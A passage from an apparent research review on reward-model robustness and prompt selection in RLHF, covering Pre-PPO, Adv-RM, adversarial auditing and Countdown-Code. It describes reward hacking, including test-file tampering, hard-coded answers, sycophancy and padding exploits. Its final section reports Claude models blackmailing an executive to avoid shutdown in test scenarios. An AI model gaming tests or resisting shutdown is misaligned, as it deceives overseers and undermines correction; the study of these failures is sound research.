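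In another setting, better accuracy on unfamiliar data did accompany a better policy. Lin and colleagues trained a DPO policy for two more rounds on new prompts, using either an explicit or an implicit reward model to label its responses. The policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model and to 11.1% with the implicit one. Both the prompts and the policy's responses had changed, so this result doesn't show which kind of robustness mattered.

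*HARVE* (2026) tests reward models on responses that resemble exploits. For each prompt, it pairs a good response with a "hacked" one and counts how often the reward model gives the good one a higher score. Averages for eight open reward models ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%, but results depended heavily on the kind of hack. In a category called "hedge stripping", one 3-billion-parameter model scored the good response higher only 21.4% of the time, and an 8-billion-parameter model 40.0%.

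A policy in training does not meet these categories in fixed proportions. If leaving out expressions of uncertainty raises the reward, the policy can learn to do it on every prompt, even if the reward model is accurate on other kinds of hack. Clymer and colleagues point out that a reward model used for training has to generalise well in the worst case, and that their tests measure only the average.

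## Five million extra prompts in ByteDance's RLHF

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added five million prompts to an existing million for policy training at ByteDance, and the resulting model was no better. It did improve when they kept only the tenth of the new prompts on which the model's answers scored lowest.

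### The prompts and the supervisors

The experiments used two language models, with about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters. The original million prompts came from public sources and human annotators, and covered maths, coding, instruction following, creative writing and logical reasoning, among other subjects. The new ones came mostly from open-source collections and covered much the same subjects, so they mainly added more examples of familiar kinds of task. (The paper's text gives five million new prompts but a figure caption gives six million, perhaps because it counts the original million too. The calculations below use five million.)

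Verifiers supervised coding and some other tasks by checking answers automatically, for example by running a program against unit tests. For the rest, a generative reward model compared the policy's answer with a reference answer and scored it from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are equally good.

In maths and logic, the reference was a known correct answer. Creative writing and role-play have no such answer, so a Bradley-Terry reward model chose the best of several pre-reinforcement-learning responses as the reference. The learned proxy that scored these tasks therefore relied on a reference chosen by another learned proxy.

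### The first run

The small model first trained on all the prompts, old and new. Its overall test score was 37.7, the same as with the original million prompts. The score peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined. The larger set gave a slightly higher score than the original in coding (51.6 instead of 50.9) and a lower one on tasks unlike those in training (39.0 instead of 40.5). Differences this small may be chance, but broader prompts ought to help most on unfamiliar tasks.

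The reward model scored about 90% of the answers to the new prompts above 0.5, which should mean that they were better than the reference answers. When Shen and colleagues read the answers, they found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated the score. The problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

Another of their findings makes the 90% figure hard to believe. They report that RLHF produced answers only about as good as the best of five responses from the model before RLHF. A fair judge should then prefer the trained policy's answer to a best-of-five reference about half the time. The paper doesn't make clear whether the judged answers came from the trained policy or from the model before RLHF. If they came from the model before RLHF, the judge should prefer them about one time in six.

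How long scores kept improving depended on the supervisor:

| Supervisor | Typical tasks | When test scores stopped improving |
|---|---|---|
| Task verifiers | Coding | Not during the run |
| Generative reward model with correct answers | Maths, logic | About step 2,800 |
| Generative reward model with references chosen by another model | Creative writing, role-play | About step 2,100, followed by a decline |

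Each supervisor judged different tasks, so this comparison can't fully separate the effect of the supervisor from the effect of the task. The paper is also inconsistent about maths. One passage lists it among the abilities that rose and then fell, while another reports steady improvement.

### Selecting prompts by their scores

Shen and colleagues call their selection method Pre-PPO, and they combined it with a change in the order of training:

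1. The small model answers each new prompt, and the generative reward model scores the answer against the reference.
2. The researchers normalise the scores within each domain, such as maths or creative writing.
3. They keep the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, or about 500,000, and add them to the original million.
4. Reinforcement learning begins with coding prompts alone, gradually adds maths, and ends with the full mixture.

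The second step, normalisation, matters because typical scores differ between domains. Suppose maths scores average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and creative writing scores average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A maths prompt that scores 0.65 is half a standard deviation above its domain's average, while a creative writing prompt that scores 0.7 is two standard deviations below. Selecting the lower raw score would keep the maths prompt, but selecting the lower normalised score keeps the creative writing one.

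The two changes together gave modest gains:

| Model | Evaluation | Original prompts | With both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion | First test set | 37.7 | 38.8 |
| 25 billion | Harder test set | 23.9 | 25.1 |
| 150 billion | First test set | 49.7 | 50.8 |
| 150 billion | Harder test set | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| 150 billion | Human ratings | 64.4 | 67.6 |

The overall gain in human ratings was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but science and maths was the only individual subject with a significant gain. These tests compare two finished models, so they don't show how much the gap would vary if ByteDance repeated the training. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a report on another ByteDance model, mentions that two reinforcement learning runs of a reasoning model can differ by as much as 10 points.

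Separate tests suggest that most of the overall gain came from selection. On the large model, selection alone raised the score on the harder test set from 34.0 to 35.1, and adding the new training order raised it to 35.4. The new order raised the coding score and the combined science and maths score by about one point each, but lowered the score on unfamiliar tasks by 0.8 points. On the small model, selection made little difference until step 2,000. After that, the model trained on the original prompts stopped improving, while the one trained on the selected prompts kept improving until step 4,000.

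Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% gave worse results, from which Shen and colleagues conclude that good prompts are scarce. But keeping more new prompts also dilutes the original ones, which fall from two thirds of the mixture at 10% to half at 20% and 29% at 50%. Without a control that used a random tenth of the new prompts, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from choosing low-scoring prompts and how much from adding fewer.

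### Bad judging, weak references or easy prompts

Shen and colleagues blame reward hacking, and the bad answers with high scores are direct evidence for it. They also sampled five responses to each prompt and measured the edit distance between them. When responses were similar, the verifiers and the reward model given correct answers still scored them differently, but the reward model without correct answers hardly distinguished between them. In open-ended tasks, the policy therefore learned mainly from large differences between responses, which may have little to do with quality.

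This doesn't show that the new prompts were unfamiliar to the reward model, because the paper gives the score distribution only for those prompts. If answers to the original million prompts also scored above parity 90% of the time, the cause would be an error common to both sets, and the source of the prompts would matter little.

Many of the high-scoring answers were worse than their references, so their scores can't be explained by the references being weak and easy to beat. Better references might still improve the judging. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that high-quality references consistently made language models better judges across five datasets.

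Wrong references are a particular danger for Pre-PPO, which selects low-scoring prompts, because a correct answer scores low when the reference is wrong. If 2% of references were wrong and all of those prompts fell in the lowest-scoring tenth, they would make up 20% of the selection. *Seed1.5-Thinking* looks for such errors in maths and science by finding problems where strong models agree with each other but not with the reference. Human experts then check the reference.

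The new prompts may also have been too easy to teach the model anything. This would explain the lack of improvement but not the bad answers, since easy prompts should waste training time without making the model worse. It is hard to tell an easy prompt from an exploitable one, because the reward rises quickly on both. *Seed1.5-Thinking*, citing Shen and colleagues, describes removing prompts whose reward had risen too much in an earlier model's training, and suggests that these prompts were too simple or already well represented. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a ByteDance model that also processes images, describes using fewer of the prompts on which reward and KL divergence rise quickly together, and also treats this pattern as a sign that the prompts are easy. Neither report compares the reward with a gold measure on those prompts, which would be needed to distinguish easy prompts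 from exploitable ones.

### Breadth and reliable judging in later work

An earlier paper, *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), found that more diverse data helped when training the reward model, but that policy training soon reached diminishing returns whatever data was added.

More prompts do seem to help when the answers can be checked. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment called Open-Reasoner-Zero, in which a model trained on 7,500 maths problems stopped improving while one trained on a curated set of 57,000 prompts kept improving. The two sets may also have differed in quality and difficulty, so size might not be the only reason.

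Several developers have since restricted their RLHF prompts to ones the reward model can judge. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often destabilised training or made it collapse. Its RLHF stage therefore reuses prompts from the reward model's own training data and leaves out maths and competitive programming. In an early experiment, including maths prompts lowered the score on a maths competition by 2%.

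*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, reports an experience similar to ByteDance's. It compared sets of prompts for the RLHF stage of a 106-billion-parameter model. One set, HelpSteer3, had more diverse tasks, but the reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, could not score them reliably. In training on that set, reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The same reward model picked the right response in fewer than half of RMGAP's sets of four responses.

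Chang and colleagues instead used about 76,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, whose responses are much shorter. Training on even these examples damaged coding and instruction following until they removed the ones with empty or otherwise faulty responses. After that, the model's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the other benchmarks they monitored during this stage changed by at most 1.3 points.

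*Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* states that prompt coverage "critically influences" reinforcement learning, but its developers aimed to match the prompts in the reward model's preference data rather than for breadth, and then balanced them across abilities. They also had strong models write several responses to each prompt, and dropped the prompt if the best score was barely above the average. Such prompts can do harm as well as waste time, because some training methods divide each response's advantage over the others by the standard deviation of the scores. Chang and colleagues calculate that if one of 16 responses scores higher than the rest, which all score the same, it gets the same advantage whether its lead is 0.1 or 1.0. A small grading error can then have as much influence as a real success.

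Prompt selection appears to have a different benefit in reasoning tasks, where it makes training more efficient. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) found that training on selected subsets worked about as well as training on the full pool, and *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) reduced the computation needed to train on maths while maintaining or improving performance. If the full pool does little harm in these tasks, unreliable judging is a more likely cause of ByteDance's problem than an excess of prompts. *Train at Moving Edge* also argues that the most useful prompts change as the policy learns, so a selection made once, as in Pre-PPO, could become outdated.

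### Verifiers as supervisors

Verifiers can be wrong too, so using one doesn't necessarily remove the need to choose between breadth and reliable judging. *Seed1.5-Thinking* uses a language model to decide whether a maths answer is equivalent to the reference. The first version was right on 82.7% of 456 cases chosen because it had handled them inconsistently. A version trained to reason before deciding was right on 99.3% of them.

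A verifier can also accurately check the wrong thing. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model answering questions about charts was rewarded only for using the right format. Its reward rose 4.7-fold, but its accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. Rewards that depended on the answer gave more than four times as much accuracy per unit of reward, although models exploited some of these too.

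*Nemotron-Cascade* describes a similar problem with instructions such as "write a summary within 300 words". A verifier that only counts words gives full marks to a bad summary, and training with one made the model's answers less appealing to people. The developers' solution for their dedicated reasoning models was to combine the two supervisors:

$$r=\begin{cases}1+\sigma(z) & \text{if the response follows the instruction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

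Here $z$ is the reward model's score, normalised across responses to the same prompt, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry loss. A response that breaks the instruction gets a reward of 0, however well written it is, while one that follows the instruction gets between 1 and 2, depending on its quality.

Another approach is to make open-ended tasks checkable, which *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) does by turning them into multiple-choice questions. This extends verification to more prompts, but choosing a good answer is a different skill from writing one. The multiple-choice format also allows guessing, so *Seed1.5-Thinking* did the opposite and rewrote its multiple-choice questions to require a written answer.

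Developers disagree about whether verifiable tasks should come first. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last, to limit the time the policy has to exploit the reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* puts RLHF first, because it makes answers shorter and less repetitive. This improved scores in maths and coding, even though the RLHF prompts included neither, but lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score on following precise instructions from 66.3% to 45.5%. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* mixes both kinds of task in every batch. *Omni-Thinker* (2025) found that ordering tasks to reduce forgetting worked better than training on all of them together, so the best order may depend on which skills the later tasks disrupt.

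### The cost to open-ended tasks

Choosing prompts that the supervisor judges well can leave gaps in coverage. Pre-PPO removed creative writing and role-play prompts whose responses differed widely, as well as maths and logic prompts whose responses were similar. Putting the maths and logic prompts back slightly improved the results, so Shen and colleagues conclude that the open-ended prompts were the harmful ones. But users will still send open-ended prompts, and the policy will have trained on fewer of them.

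Shen and colleagues' results show no clear harm to open-ended tasks. Human ratings of creative writing rose by 2.5 points, though this could be chance (p = 0.09), and the model's creative responses were more varied than those of the model trained on the original prompts. But the rating is a single average for creative writing, so performance could still have declined on the kinds of request that the selection left out.

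The model in *Rufus-Air* beat the official version built on the same base model on every reported benchmark except creative writing, where it scored 53.0% compared with the official version's 60.3%. The narrow choice of RLHF prompts may have contributed to this gap, but the model scored only 38.6% before RLHF, so earlier training probably matters too.

Apple's approach may preserve more variety. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a separate reward model, used only to select prompts, that estimates how well its predictions would match people's preferences. Apple compares each prompt with others of similar meaning and keeps those with the highest estimated agreement. This should retain some prompts from subjects that are hard to judge, although if the reward model is inaccurate across a whole subject, even the best prompts in it may be exploitable.

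## Adversarial training of reward models

Adversarial training searches for responses that the reward model misjudges and adds them to its training data with corrected labels. This search finds rare mistakes faster than random sampling does. In one set of experiments, adversarial training let RLHF run two to three times as long before the policy got worse. But a search that relies on disagreement between reward models misses the errors those models share.

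### Redwood Research's injury classifier

In early work, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a classifier to flag any sentence that introduced an injury into a story (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). People did most of the searching for its mistakes. Contractors wrote injurious sentences that the classifier passed as safe, and GPT-3 paraphrased them to produce more. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round. In the last round, the contractors had a tool that suggested replacement words and highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier.

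With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final version. Without it, they needed 20 minutes for the original and 44 for the final version. On ordinary story excerpts, each classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries.

A few months later, Daniel Ziegler (posting as dmz, 2022) gave a more sober account in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. After the paper came out, a colleague took about 40 minutes to write a plainly violent sentence that the final classifier rated as almost certainly safe. Many contractors had found simple tactics and used them repeatedly. Ziegler suspected that the classifier had mostly learned to recognise telltale signs of the contractors' examples, without becoming more reliable on others.

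### How Adv-RM finds and uses exploits

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated the search. Their method, Adv-RM, needs two reward models: the target, which the researchers want to improve, and another for comparison. One round works as follows:

1. A language model, the adversarial policy, learns to write responses that the target scores highly and the comparison model scores low. It uses the same prompts as ordinary RLHF.
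2. A filter keeps a response only if the target scores it above the average for ordinary responses to that prompt and the two models disagree about it unusually strongly. The disagreement must be at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average on ordinary responses.
3. Each remaining response becomes the rejected half of a new comparison. The preferred half is an ordinary response that the target scored above average.
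4. The researchers add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch.

They then repeated the search against the new reward model. After two rounds it no longer succeeded, so they stopped.

No person labels the new pairs. Instead, the method assumes that a response is bad if the two models' scores for it differ enough and the comparison model gives it a low score. The prompts stay the same throughout, so Adv-RM improves response coverage but does not change prompt coverage.

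Bukharin and colleagues tested the assumption in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplying the true scores. They counted a search as successful if it found a response that the target reward model scored above average but whose true score was at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The search succeeded on 93% of training prompts and all the test prompts. The success rate on training prompts fell to 73% without the filter, and to 16% when the search weighted both reward models' scores equally instead of giving more weight to the comparison model's.

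Ordinary over-optimisation rarely produced such bad responses. When the researchers trained a policy against the target for three times the best number of steps, its responses met the same standard on only 1–3% of prompts. Many of its responses were good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. The search therefore finds more serious failures than a typical RLHF run does, but a typical run may not exploit those failures.

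The search also worked on three leading reward models. In samples of 50 responses for each, human annotators confirmed 100% of the exploits of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA and 79% for NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model. The models had different weaknesses, and exploits of one mostly failed on the others. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that simply repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to responses without punctuation.

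### When disagreement indicates low quality

Disagreement between reward models is a common measure of uncertainty, and some RLHF methods subtract it from every response's score. Bukharin and colleagues found that it barely predicts the quality of ordinary responses. Its correlation with true score was −0.05 for responses from the original model and −0.70 for responses from the adversarial policy. If the relationship is linear, disagreement accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in quality among the original model's responses and 49% among the adversarial policy's.

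Part of the difference may be statistical. The models disagreed more on the adversarial policy's responses, and correlations tend to be stronger when a quantity varies more. The target's scores were also similar for the two sets of responses, so high disagreement mostly meant a low score from the comparison model, which was trained to predict quality.

The result suggests using disagreement to find exploits for retraining, rather than to penalize every response during RLHF. When most responses are ordinary, such a penalty mainly adds noise.

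### Longer RLHF runs

The retrained reward models made RLHF more stable. The paper's introduction reports that training could continue for three times as many steps without reward hacking, while the results section gives two to three times for the experiments with real preference data. Ordinary RLHF produced its best policy after about 80 steps in those experiments, so the improvement is roughly 80 to 160 extra steps. AI judges and another reward model, not people, assessed the policies.

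In the experiments with a known true score, the best policy was only slightly better than the best from the other methods. The main benefit is therefore a wider margin for error in deciding when to stop. The gain on a standard benchmark of reward models was less than one percentage point. The process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

Adding about 1,000 pairs containing exploits gave the best policy, and adding more made it worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the exploits were too similar, so the reward model overfitted to them. The method can therefore have its own coverage problem, because more examples of the same exploit add little new information.

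"Adversarial Training of Reward Models" also compares Adv-RM with RRM, an earlier method that doesn't search for adversarial responses. RRM adds comparisons between a response to the prompt and a randomly chosen response to some other prompt, which teaches the reward model to check whether a response is relevant. RRM performed well, but RLHF was less stable with it than with Adv-RM. This supports searching for training examples rather than sampling them at random, though the two methods also teach the reward model different things.

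### Why shared errors stay hidden

Suppose two reward models score a response as

$$r_1 = q + b + e_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_2 = q + b + e_2,$$

where $q$ is the response's true quality, $b$ is a bias that both models have, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are their separate errors. Their disagreement is

$$r_1 - r_2 = e_1 - e_2.$$

A bias that both models share cancels out in the difference between their scores, however large it is. If both overrate padding by 0.3 points, the difference is the same as if neither did.

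Adv-RM's search makes this worse by giving more weight to the comparison model's score. With weight $\lambda$, the quantity that the adversarial policy maximises is

$$r_1 - \lambda r_2 = (1-\lambda)(q+b) + e_1 - \lambda e_2.$$

If $\lambda$ is 10, padding that adds 0.3 to both scores lowers this quantity by 2.7. The policy therefore learns to avoid the shared exploit as well as good responses. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss a response if all the reward models wrongly rate it highly.

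Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share biases. In the experiments with a known true score, the two reward models differed only in the order of their training data, so any preference for padding in the labels would have influenced both. A comparison model trained on different data and built on a different language model should share fewer errors, but the raters behind both datasets may still have similar tastes.

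The results with AI judges hint at the same problem. Llama 405B confirmed 99% of the exploits of the Skywork model and 82% for the largest NVIDIA model. For NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model, which is built on Llama, it confirmed only 24%, while people confirmed 83%. The judge may miss some of the same flaws as that model.

### Searches that don't need a second reward model

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use a single reward model to guide the search for its own errors. They start with a language model that usually gives good responses and steer its choice of words towards low reward scores. This should produce good responses that the reward model underrates. To find bad responses that the reward model overrates, they start with a language model trained on reversed preferences and steer towards high scores.

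The researchers searched for variants of only 5% of the training pairs, the ones the reward model already fitted best. The corrections made the dataset about 10% larger, whereas RRM made it eight times as large. On average, the corrected reward models held up better when the researchers padded responses or changed how harmful words appeared in them. They did slightly worse when those words were put in capitals, so the correction may have moved a little of the error instead of removing it.

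Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. These drops amount to about three and nine pairs out of 512, respectively.

In principle, this method can find errors that all reward models share, because it labels a response good or bad based on the language model that wrote it. But that language model learned from the same preferences as the reward model. If the raters liked padding, padded responses would count as good, and the method would not correct the reward model for overrating them. Pathmanathan and Huang stopped their reinforcement learning early, so their results don't show whether RLHF could safely run for longer. They don't claim that the search can generate every failure.

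Another approach is to change a response in ways that could not improve it and check whether its score rises. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) uses changes such as inserting an unrelated sentence and swapping letters or words. If the score rises, the reward model has made an error, even if every other reward model would make it too. Training penalises the reward model for scoring the altered version above the original.

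Training against one kind of change often gave little protection against other kinds. Training against several kinds together worked better, and reward models trained this way reduced reward hacking in RLHF. Paraphrases were left out of the combination because training on them had added little robustness.

This test works only for changes that are clearly not improvements. It is hard to apply to sycophancy, for example, because a model should agree with a user who is correct. A developer would need to know the correct answer to tell warranted agreement from flattery.

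### Adversarial Reward Auditing

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) test how much exploitation Adv-RM leaves and propose an alternative. They train a language model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a fixed reward model. At the same time, they train a small classifier, the Auditor, to tell the Hacker's responses from responses people preferred. The Hacker also earns reward for avoiding detection, so each has to keep adapting to the other.

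The Auditor receives the reward model's internal activations as well as its score. Two responses can get the same score for different reasons, and the activations may show the difference. In one test, the average reward score was 0.91 for genuine responses and 0.89 for exploits. On average, the Auditor put the probability of being genuine at 82% for the genuine responses and 19% for the exploits.

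The researchers then freeze the Auditor and use it in RLHF to reduce the reward for suspicious responses:

$$r_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = r(x,y)\,a(x,y)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $a$ is the Auditor's probability that the response is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets how severe the reduction is. With $\gamma = 2$ and the averages above, the reward falls to 0.61 for a genuine response and to 0.03 for an exploit. The formula works only for positive scores, since multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.

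The main comparison used Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing the visible tests by exploiting them instead of solving the problem.

| Training | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RLHF | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| RLHF with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| RLHF after retraining the reward model on the exploits found | 43.1% | 32.3% |
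| Full method, with the Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Adv-RM removed about 30% of the sycophancy and 36% of the code gaming, so much of the problem remained, even though its developers found that their search failed after two rounds. Shared bias is a plausible reason for the remaining sycophancy, since raters' preference for responses that agree with them would affect both reward models. The results don't establish this, because Beigi and colleagues did not measure how far the reward models agreed about sycophantic responses.

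Retraining the reward model on the discovered exploits did only slightly better than Adv-RM. The full method beat Adv-RM by a larger margin, especially in code gaming, which suggests that how developers use exploits can matter as much as which ones they find. A retrained reward model has to fit the exploits and all the original comparisons with a single score, whereas the Auditor specialises in detecting exploits.

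The variety of stored exploits also mattered. The Auditor trained partly on a store of the Hacker's earlier successes, which kept it from forgetting old exploits. Raising the store's capacity from 250 exploits to 1,000 lowered the code-gaming rate from 25.0% to 18.4%, but doubling it to 2,000 lowered the rate only to 18.1%.

The labels are a possible weakness, because a response counted as genuine if people had preferred it in the original dataset and as an exploit if the Hacker wrote it. The Auditor may therefore have learned partly to recognise the Hacker's writing, much as Ziegler suspected that Redwood's classifier had learned to recognise the contractors' writing. Using prompts from the same distribution for both groups makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The lower rates of sycophancy and code gaming are better evidence, because they don't depend on those labels.

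Beigi and colleagues accept that their method may not correct faults in the preference data itself. If people often preferred flattering responses, the Auditor learned to treat some flattery as genuine, though it could still detect flattery more extreme than anything in the data. The method also needs access to the reward model's internal activations, which a developer using another company's model may not have.

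### Whether exploitation moves to other tasks

A policy that learns to exploit the reward on one task may also start to exploit others. An earlier version of the study by Beigi and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B. They trained the Hacker on one kind of task and measured all three kinds of exploitation:

| Trained on | Sycophancy | Length bias | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the model before RLHF) | 36.2% | 8.1% | 4.2% |
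| Sycophancy tasks | 72.4% | 35.2% | 28.3% |
| Length-bias tasks | 41.8% | 52.3% | 22.6% |
| Coding tasks | 58.7% | 31.4% | 61.3% |
| All three | 68.9% | 78.1% | 59.7% |

Training on code gaming raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, even though the Hacker had no chat data and no reward for sycophancy. Training on sycophancy also increased code gaming.

Compared with training on each task alone, training on all three increased length bias but slightly reduced sycophancy and code gaming, although the paper describes the combined training as amplifying the effects. Broadening the policy's training tasks gave little protection when each task had a reward the policy could exploit.

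The same version tested whether an Auditor trained on one kind of exploitation helps with the others. The table adds the result for RLHF with a KL penalty and no Auditor, since training with the Auditor also included such a penalty:

| Auditor trained on | Code gaming | Sycophancy | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 61.3% | 72.4% | 347 |
| No Auditor, with a KL penalty | 48.5% | 58.3% | 268 |
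| Sycophancy | 48.2% | 38.4% | 178 |
| Length bias | 51.6% | 42.1% | 162 |
| Code gaming | 19.6% | 54.8% | 246 |
| All three | 21.4% | 39.2% | 165 |

Protection against either sycophancy or length bias carried over well to the other. The two exploits also produced similar activations in the reward model, and an Auditor trained on one could detect the other almost as well.

Beigi and colleagues also call the transfer to and from code gaming meaningful, but their baseline is RLHF without a KL penalty. Compared with the KL penalty alone, an Auditor trained on sycophancy made almost no difference to code gaming, and one trained on length bias did slightly worse. This fits their detection results, in which both Auditors recognised code gaming only a little better than chance. The comparison is rough because the strength of the KL penalty may have differed between the runs.

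An Auditor trained on all three kinds of exploit did nearly as well as the three specialised Auditors, so the broader coverage didn't push the policy from one of these exploits to another. But the study measured only these three, which the researchers had chosen in advance, so it would not have detected a move to a fourth, such as sounding more confident than the policy should.

### Exploits in Countdown-Code

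*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) measures more exactly how exploitation spreads. In its main task, a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with a test, and can edit both. It earns its reward if the test passes, so it can either solve the problem or tamper with the files. The researchers separately check each answer against the original problem, which gives them an exact gold measure of whether the model solved it. The reward comes from a test program, so the experiment doesn't show how a learned reward model fails.

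Only two of the eight models learned to cheat when reinforcement learning was their only additional training. The researchers then gave the others preliminary training on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. After this training, several more models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, though Llama-3.1-8B did not. One of those that did, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated on 96% of problems in the final evaluation.

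When the researchers removed the cheating examples before the preliminary training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the problems, the best result of any condition. Fewer than 200 of the 15,600 examples had caused the difference. A filter that relied on the proxy could not remove them, because they all had full marks.

Three models then took two other coding tests without further training. The figures are the share of solutions passing the visible tests that an AI monitor judged to be cheating:

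| Model | HumanEval before training | HumanEval after training | LeetCode after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | Not stated | 17% | 10% |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had learned to replace the test with one that always passed, but on HumanEval the models typically cheated by writing solutions that returned the expected answers to the visible examples. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit rewards, not just a particular technique. A reward model or monitor trained to recognise the original trick might therefore miss the new one.

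The transfer may be weaker on tasks that look less familiar. The HumanEval prompts had almost the same format as the training prompts, with two files to edit and a statement that only passing solutions would earn a reward. The cheating rate excludes solutions that fail the visible tests, so it could rise partly because the models produced fewer honest solutions that passed. The monitor's agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial.

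When the researchers cut the reward for the original exploit during training, the new one also became less common. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 38% to as low as 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode, so exploitation didn't simply move from the training task to the other tests. The penalty depended on detecting tampering, which was easy here because a program could check whether the files had changed. Developers have no such check for most errors of a learned reward model.

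### When a search stops finding failures

A search that finds nothing may simply have been too short. Without a tool, contractors found one failure every 44 minutes on average in Redwood's final classifier. If failures turn up at a steady average rate, an hour's search has a 26% chance of finding none. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 rounds of changes to each text, with up to 256 candidates in each round, and found that smaller searches could make models look more robust than they were.

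Searching for longer doesn't help if the search can't reach the failure. Adv-RM could run indefinitely without finding a response that both reward models overrate, because its objective steers away from such responses. A long run of failed attempts also doesn't put a statistical bound on how many errors remain. That would require random samples of the responses the policy will give, and neither contractors nor an adversarial policy provides those.

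Retraining can also make the search fail without correcting the underlying error. In Adv-RM's new pairs, the rejected response always comes from the adversarial policy, so a reward model can fit them by learning to recognise that policy's style. The search will then fail even if the model still makes the same mistake on ordinary prose. dmz thought more frequent retraining might help, because contractors would have to make their examples look like ordinary text to get past the classifier.

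Some failures that remain after adversarial training may have been present from the start. Ziegler and colleagues tested the examples that fooled their final classifier on earlier versions, and most fooled those too. Training had apparently fixed the failures that were easier to find and left others in place. A policy in RLHF may find the remaining failures even if the earlier search did not, because the policy is trained for a different objective and writes different responses.

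For this reason, Bukharin and colleagues consider the time until reward hacking appears in RLHF the only known reliable measure of a reward model's robustness. Determining that time requires a gold measure, and they warn that human evaluation can miss small declines.

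## Wider prompts in Claude's safety training

Anthropic widened the range of prompts in its safety training after Claude models it released in 2025 behaved badly in situations that the training had hardly covered. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that the wider prompts helped a little and that improving the responses in the training data helped much more.

### The blackmail scenarios

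The problem appeared when Anthropic tested models as agents, which use tools such as email rather than only chat with a user. In one fictional scenario, the model reads that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* explains that the researchers deliberately left the models no harmless way to achieve their goals. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the later research. Researchers call such a test a honeypot because it gives the model a tempting chance to misbehave.

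Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The safety training might have rewarded this behaviour by accident, training in other skills might have produced it as a side effect, or the safety training might have had a gap. They favour the third. Nearly all of the safety training was chat, with no tools for the model to use. In an unfamiliar setting, the model reverted to behaviour learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. That text includes many science-fiction stories about dangerous AIs, and the model may have continued the scenario as such a story would.

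They offer several pieces of evidence:

- In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour to the Claude character. But the rate was still high with the name Claude.
- Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour, with no change to the later stages of training.
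- When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its safety training on a smaller model, the rate fell slightly and soon levelled off. If the safety rewards had encouraged misbehaviour, it should have risen.

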